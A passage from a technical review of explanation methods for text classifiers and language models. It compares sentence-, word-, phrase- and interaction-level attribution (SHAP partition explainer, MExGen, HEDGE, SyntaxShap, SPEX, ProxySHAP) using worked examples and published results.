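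The study was also a narrow test of sentence-level explanation. Participants guessed the correct label of the text, not the classifier's prediction. Zafar and colleagues chose this task because the classifiers were right more than 90% of the time and because people often use such tools to help with labelling. But a participant could do well by reading the text and ignoring the highlights, which is harder when the task is to predict the classifier's mistakes. The sentence highlights were also cut to length, so the study compared one continuous stretch of text with the same number of scattered words.

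Other user studies don't settle the question. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, an October 2026 study of tools that detect fake reviews, participants mostly judged word highlighting negatively, though a few liked it for quick reading.

The alternative there was a written explanation, not highlighted sentences. One participant asked for a short note beside each highlight saying why it was relevant, and that complaint would apply to sentence highlights too.

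### Comparisons that hold something constant

Zafar and colleagues ran another test that comes close to isolating the effect of the removed unit. They deleted whole sentences in order of importance until the classifier changed its prediction, and recorded how much of the text was gone. They did this with both direct and summed SHAP scores on the same texts. Direct scores required less deletion in all 12 cases, by 4 to 17 percentage points. For BERT on IMDB, the classifier changed its prediction after 61% of the text was deleted using direct scores, and 68% using summed scores. This is good evidence that SHAP better explains the effect of removing sentences when its scores are computed by removing sentences. The result has the same limit as GUTEK's, because the test deletes the same unit that the direct scores are based on.

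In *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024) kept the units the same and changed the algorithm. They explained summaries and answers written by language models, using the change in the model's output in place of a class score. Their variant of LIME, called C-LIME, removes only a few units at a time and uses a number of queries proportional to the number of units. In a test on news summaries, C-LIME was better than an ordinary LIME at finding the parts whose removal changed the output most, even though the ordinary LIME was given the same sentences and phrases and at least as many queries.

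So an explainer can improve without changing the unit, and some of GUTEK's lead over LIME may come from its bias towards small removals. The test again favours one method, here C-LIME, because the test removes only the top-ranked part of the text and so stays close to the original, as C-LIME does. The simpler method of removing one unit at a time did nearly as well as C-LIME in several settings. On questions about SQuAD passages, it scored 59.9, against 61.2 for C-LIME (higher is better).

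Monteiro Paes and colleagues also asked 88 machine-learning practitioners whether they preferred explanations that scored only sentences or ones that scored smaller parts as well, and found no significant difference.

More recent work often converts all explainers to the same unit before comparing them, but not always in the same way. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) runs LIME on sentences and sums the token scores of gradient methods. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) averages token scores instead, and its perturbation methods remove whole sentences to save computation. Averaging removes the advantage that long sentences get from a sum, but it can also give a low score to a sentence with one decisive word and many unimportant ones.

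The results of Rezaee and colleagues suggest that these choices matter. They gave a language model a list of facts about a person, one per sentence, and used explainers to identify which facts led to each sentence of the biography it wrote. They then checked how often one explainer's top fact ranked in another's top two. For LIME and an explainer that removes one sentence at a time, the rate was 63% to 76%, depending on which served as the reference. When either was checked against the two gradient methods, the rate was 21% to 41%. Explainers that remove the same unit tend to agree with each other, whether or not they are right. Gradients also differ from deletion in other ways, so the unit may not be the main cause of the lower agreement.

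### When words are the better unit

A sentence-level explanation of a one-sentence text is useless because its only score is the difference between the classifier's outputs for the full text and the empty text, which the user could get without an explainer. This rules out sentence units for headlines, many social media posts and short texts like those in SST2 and e-SNLI. For texts of two or three sentences, the explanation may still add little that wasn't obvious.

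Sentences are also too coarse when the evidence is one word in a long sentence. In QUACKIE's Wikipedia passages, a sentence averages 27 words, so even a correct explanation leaves about 27 candidates. This matters most when a developer is looking for a fault. The film-review classifier, for example, had learned to treat the name "quentin" as a sign of a positive review. Suppose its input includes the sentence "Quentin and his excellent cast turn a thin story into two hours of pleasure." A sentence-level explainer may correctly give this sentence the highest score, but the developer will probably assume that the classifier responded to "excellent" and "pleasure", and miss the fault. A word-level explanation might expose the name.

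Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *TokenShapley* that sentence-level attribution can also fall short for people checking a generated answer, when they want the source of a specific number, year or name. Their token-level method was 11% to 23% more accurate than earlier ones on four benchmarks. These benchmarks score token-level attribution, so the test and the best-scoring method use the same unit, as with QUACKIE and GUTEK.

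Words are also better for finding a small edit that changes a decision. In the deletion test on IMDB with BERT, removing the most important tokens changed the prediction after 15% of the review was gone, compared with 61% for sentences. Zafar and colleagues point out that the important words are often spread across the whole review, so deleting the sentences that contain them removes most of the text. The 15% figure may overstate the advantage of tokens, because removing key words also makes a review less natural. But someone who wants to know which few words to change in a rejected application will get little help from sentences that cover more than half of it.

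## Explanations that combine several levels

A user often can't know in advance whether the evidence is one word or a whole sentence. Several methods avoid having to choose one unit size by using several in the same explanation. One of them, the partition explainer, is the SHAP library's default for text, so people who use SHAP on text usually get its scores rather than KernelSHAP's.

### SHAP's partition explainer

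The partition explainer needs a tree that joins neighbouring tokens into larger and larger groups. The text masker in SHAP computes this tree from the string alone, without running the classifier. The explainer then divides the credit from the top down.

1. Run the classifier on the full text and on the fully masked text. The difference between the two scores is the credit to divide.
2. Take the two branches at the top of the tree and run the classifier with only one of them present, then only the other.
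3. Give each branch the average of two effects: what it adds when the other branch is missing, and what it adds when the other is present.
4. Repeat this inside each branch, once with the other branch missing and once with it present, and average the results. Each further level doubles the number of such cases.
5. Stop at single tokens or when the query budget runs out. If a group is still whole at that point, its tokens share its score equally.

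For the spam email "Claim your prize. Now!", the filter adds 1 if all four words are present and another 0.3 if "now" is present. If the top of the tree separates the two sentences, the first split gives them their direct scores, as before, of 0.5 for "Claim your prize" and 0.8 for "Now!"

Suppose the first sentence then splits into "claim your" and "prize". Neither part adds anything when "now" is missing. When "now" is present, each part adds 1 if the other is already there and 0 if it isn't, so it adds 0.5 on average. Averaging over the two cases gives each part 0.25. The last split gives "claim" and "your" 0.125 each.

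Other trees give other scores.

| Tree | claim | your | prize | now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ((claim, your), prize), now | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.8 |
| (claim, (your, prize)), now | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.8 |
| (claim, your), (prize, now) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| No tree (Shapley values) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

The filter treats "claim", "your" and "prize" identically, but "prize" gets twice the score of "claim" with the first tree and half its score with the second. A reader who doesn't know which tree was used could easily mistake the difference between the words' scores for a fact about the filter.

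These scores are Owen values. Fulop (2024), in *Levels Structures for Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, traces them to Owen's 1977 work. SHAP's *Simple California Demo 2.0* notes that the version for groups within groups is also called Winter values. This version allows more than two branches at a split, but the computation doubles with each extra branch. *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (2026), which works on images, warns that the method's value depends critically on how the groups are defined, and the email is an example of this in text.

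In return, scores agree across levels, since according to the SHAP documentation a group in the tree always gets the credit it would have had as a single feature. With the first two trees, the scores of the three words in the first sentence sum to 0.5, the sentence's direct score. With the third tree they sum to 0.75, because that tree joins "prize" to "now" across the full stop. Anyone adding up partition scores by sentence should therefore check that each sentence is a group in the tree.

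The tree also saves queries. A balanced tree over $d$ tokens needs about $2d^2/3$ queries for exact Owen values, or roughly 13,000 for 138 words. (A lopsided tree that splits off one token at a time needs all $2^d$.) In practice the explainer often stops earlier, so the result mixes units.

In SHAP's tutorial *Positive vs. Negative Sentiment Classification*, the explanation of one film review gives "good" its own score of 0.268, while the nine tokens of "am willing to put up with a lot." share a score of 0.016. The groups also change with the form of the output. In another review, "hardly" and "profound" have separate scores when the tutorial explains probabilities but share one when it explains log-odds. The same happens to "interesting" and "by", which do not form a natural phrase.

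### Opening only the best sentences

A coarse-to-fine search scores the sentences first and then splits the highest-scoring ones into smaller units. MExGen, the framework Monteiro Paes and colleagues built for language models with long inputs, splits the chosen sentences into words or phrases, keeps the others whole, and runs the explainer again on this mixed set of units. It splits one sentence for questions about SQuAD passages and up to three for news summaries. For the summaries, it cuts the sentences into phrases of at most ten tokens using a parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of a sentence. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* used the SQuAD procedure in 2026 to explain the answers of its three language models.

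A language model outputs text, so MExGen has to turn that text into a number. If the model's probabilities are available, MExGen uses the average log probability of the tokens in the original answer. If not, it measures how similar the new answer is to the original.

The table shows the saving for a passage of 138 words in five sentences, where the best sentence has 28 words.

| Units | Queries, removing each unit once | Queries, ten per unit |
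|---|---|---|
| All 138 words | 139 | 1,380 |
| Five sentences, then the words of the best one | 34 | about 350 |

The 34 queries are the full text, five texts with one sentence missing, and 28 with one word missing. With ten queries per unit, the first round needs at most 32 queries because five sentences have only 32 masks. The second round has 32 units (28 words and four whole sentences) and takes 320 queries. In both cases, the search needs about three quarters fewer queries. The reduction is larger for longer texts. For 100 sentences of 20 words each, the two rounds have 219 units in total instead of 2,000.

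The search can also miss the evidence. Suppose a classifier flags medical notes for review, and one sentence of a note mentions warfarin and another mentions aspirin. Either drug alone lowers the score by 0.4 because both are routine, but together they raise it by 0.2 because the combination can cause bleeding. A third sentence, about a fall, adds 0.5.

The Shapley values of the drug sentences are 0.1 each, the average of −0.4 and 0.6, and the sentence about the fall gets 0.5. A search that breaks down only the highest-scoring sentence will never reach either drug name, even though removing either drug from the full note lowers the classifier's score by 0.6, more than removing the fall does. MExGen's rule for summaries would also skip both drug sentences, because it requires an attribution score of at least 30% to 50% of the largest, depending on the model and explainer. Removing one sentence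 at a time would identify both drug sentences, but it fails when two sentences state the same evidence, since removing either one changes nothing.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared MExGen with the partition explainer by removing the highest-scoring parts of the input, up to 20% of the tokens, and measuring how much the output changed. Both methods had similar query budgets. Higher scores are better. C-LIME is their variant of LIME, and the method in the third column removes one unit at a time.

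| Task and model | MExGen with C-LIME | MExGen, one unit at a time | Partition explainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM summaries, DistilBart | 14.7 | 14.1 | 10.7 |
| XSUM summaries, Flan-UL2 | 21.3 | 18.4 | 20.0 |
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries, DistilBart | 13.5 | 13.2 | 9.7 |
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries, Flan-UL2 | 31.7 | 28.3 | 30.7 |
| SQuAD answers, Flan-T5-Large | 61.2 | 59.9 | 59.4 |

MExGen's lead is large for DistilBart and small for the other two models. In the user study of 88 practitioners, perceived faithfulness did not differ significantly between C-LIME and the partition explainer (p = 0.57). The split between mixed and sentence-level explanations was 56.2% to 43.8%, which was also not a significant difference.

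None of these tests used a known ground truth, though SQuAD's answer positions could have been used to check both the sentence and the words inside it.

### Phrases and grammar

A sentence is often too large a unit and a word too small, and phrases are the obvious compromise. Chen, Zheng and Ji (2020), in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection*, let the classifier determine the phrases. Their method, HEDGE, starts with the whole text and splits it where the two sides interact least, then splits one of the pieces in the same way, and so on down to single words. For two neighbouring spans $a$ and $b$, the interaction is

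$$v(S \cup \{a,b\}) - v(S \cup \{a\}) - v(S \cup \{b\}) + v(S),$$

averaged over sets $S$ of nearby spans. In the review "not good" this is 0.7 − 0.1 + 0.6 + 0 = 1.2, so HEDGE would try to keep the two words together for as long as possible. It scores each span by showing the classifier that span alone and measuring how far the predicted class leads the next most likely one. In "a waste of good performance", LIME picked out "waste", while HEDGE's highest-scoring span was "waste of good", which shows that the classifier didn't count "good" as praise.

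Chen and colleagues tested HEDGE by deleting the top 20% of words and measuring the average fall in probability. For BERT on IMDB reviews the fall was 0.411, against 0.355 for Shapley values from sampled orders, 0.335 for removing one word at a time, 0.223 for KernelSHAP and 0.060 for LIME. The test uses only the scores of single words from the bottom of the hierarchy, so it doesn't evaluate the phrases. It shows that running the classifier on one word at a time is a good way to rank words for deletion. LIME's figure is suspiciously low. Chen and colleagues conclude that LIME can't fully explain BERT, but Bastings and colleagues found that LIME almost always located a single token planted in IMDB reviews for BERT.

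Another test does address the phrases, by scattering the words of the top span across the text and measuring how much the probability falls. For an LSTM on IMDB, it fell by 0.050 for HEDGE's spans and 0.038 for those of ACD, an earlier method that builds its hierarchy from the bottom up. For BERT, it fell by 0.103 for HEDGE's spans.

Nine crowd workers also guessed the LSTM's predictions on 100 reviews from the top feature alone. Their guesses matched 89% of the time with HEDGE, 85% with LIME and 56% with KernelSHAP, so HEDGE led LIME by only four reviews in 100. HEDGE was not tested against known evidence.

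HEDGE can join only neighbouring words, as *PE* (2024) also points out, so it cannot put "warfarin" and "aspirin" into one unit without including every word between them. *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification Without Connecting Rules* (2022) removes this restriction, but needs about $n^2$ attribution scores for a text of $n$ words, or about 19,000 for 138 words. Each score takes many queries if it comes from LIME.

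*SyntaxShap* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2024) uses grammar as the structure instead. It explains a language model's choice of the next token using a dependency tree, in which each word hangs from the word it depends on and the main verb is usually at the top. SyntaxShap calculates scores much as Shapley values do, but allows only groups that contain every word above a certain level, plus any of the words at that level. In a five-word sentence with one word at the top and two at each of the next two levels, SyntaxShap adds a word at the bottom to six groups instead of 16. The scores no longer sum to the model's output, because SyntaxShap leaves out most of the orders in which one could build up the sentence.

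In the main test, Amara and colleagues kept the top-scoring half of each sentence and measured how much the probabilities of the ten most likely next tokens changed. A smaller change is better. SyntaxShap-W gives more weight to words near the top of the syntax tree.

| Explainer | Mistral 7B, Negation | Mistral 7B, ROCStories | GPT-2, Negation | GPT-2, ROCStories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.574 | 0.657 | 0.501 | 0.578 |
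| LIME | 0.577 | 0.660 | 0.555 | 0.591 |
| Removing one token at a time | 0.594 | 0.705 | 0.239 | 0.253 |
| Shapley values from sampled orders | 0.684 | 0.723 | 0.251 | 0.284 |
| Partition explainer | 0.599 | 0.667 | 0.462 | 0.551 |
| SyntaxShap | 0.499 | 0.612 | 0.273 | 0.357 |
| SyntaxShap-W | 0.449 | 0.637 | 0.259 | 0.414 |

SyntaxShap does best on Mistral 7B, but the other explainers do worse than random scores on that model, which casts doubt on both the test and those explainers. On GPT-2, removing one token at a time does better than SyntaxShap. Amara and colleagues describe the partition explainer as based on HEDGE, and they take SyntaxShap's lead over it as evidence that syntax is a better way to group words than HEDGE's. But SHAP's masker computes its tree without running the classifier, so it can't be using HEDGE's interactions.

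One experiment by Amara and colleagues comes close to a test with known evidence. They selected 22 sentences in which Mistral 7B had ignored a negation, for example by continuing "A father is not a" with "father". SyntaxShap ranked the negation as the most important word in more than 80% of them. Amara and colleagues conclude that faithful explanations can conflict with human expectations, but the explanations could also be wrong. The dataset contains each sentence with and without its negation, so they could have checked whether the negation changed the model's prediction. The negation left the next token unchanged in 90 of a sample of 267 such pairs.

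The method works on one sentence at a time, so it can't yet connect evidence in different sentences. The tests used English sentences of 5 to 15 tokens.

### Listing the interactions

If the levels disagree because of interactions between units, an explainer can report those interactions directly. SPEX, by Kang and colleagues, searches for the few groups of units that matter most. They tried it on a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people. GPT-4o mini wrongly rejected the statement "You should not pull the lever" 92.1% of the time. SHAP attributed the error mostly to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a harmful interaction among both occurrences of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model matched the text to the famous puzzle and answered that instead. These words are spread over several sentences, so no single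 phrase or sentence could have shown the interaction.

A HotpotQA question may need facts from up to three sentences, which annotators have marked. At every query budget tested, SPEX's top interactions matched the marked sentences better than those found by two older interaction methods. Like other human rationales, these marks show which sentences people consider necessary, which may differ from the ones the model used.

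Explaining a 138-word text still takes many queries: roughly 27,000 for SPEX with its original settings, and about 2,000 to 8,000 for ProxySPEX, its successor by Butler and colleagues. ProxySPEX relies on nesting, the tendency of important groups to contain smaller important groups. Nesting was strong in film reviews and image captions, where on average more than 80% of the groups made by dropping one member from a top-ranked group were also top-ranked. On four datasets, the ProxySPEX surrogate predicted the outputs for masked inputs about 15% to 25% better than a linear one.

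*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) improved on this with ProxySHAP. Like ProxySPEX, it fits decision trees to the classifier's outputs, but it extracts the interactions much faster and can then correct for what the trees missed. The correction helps mainly with fewer than 30 units. With more units, it needs far more than $d^{k-1}$ queries to help, where $d$ is the number of units and $k$ is the largest group size. For groups of up to three among 138 words, $d^{k-1}$ is about 19,000.

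Thies and colleagues had exact answers for most of their 54 datasets. They ran every mask for inputs with up to 25 units, calculated the interactions of larger tree models directly, and built artificial problems from randomly chosen interactions. ProxySHAP's error was lower than ProxySPEX's, often by orders of magnitude. Many of the explained models were decision trees, which favours a method that fits trees, but the advantage remained on other models. This ground truth can show whether the interactions are correct for a given way of masking, but not whether the masked texts reveal anything about the decision on the original text.

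With a list of interactions, the user doesn't have to choose a single unit. The spam filter has only two interactions, which are enough to calculate its word scores, its sentence scores and the Owen values for any tree without running the filter again. For a real classifier, the list is only an estimate. ProxySPEX fits it to texts with about half their words removed at random, and almost none of those texts is missing exactly one whole sentence. A sentence score calculated from the list is therefore an extrapolation. The user can check how well the list predicts the classifier's output on such texts by removing each sentence in turn, which takes only five more queries for a five-sentence passage.
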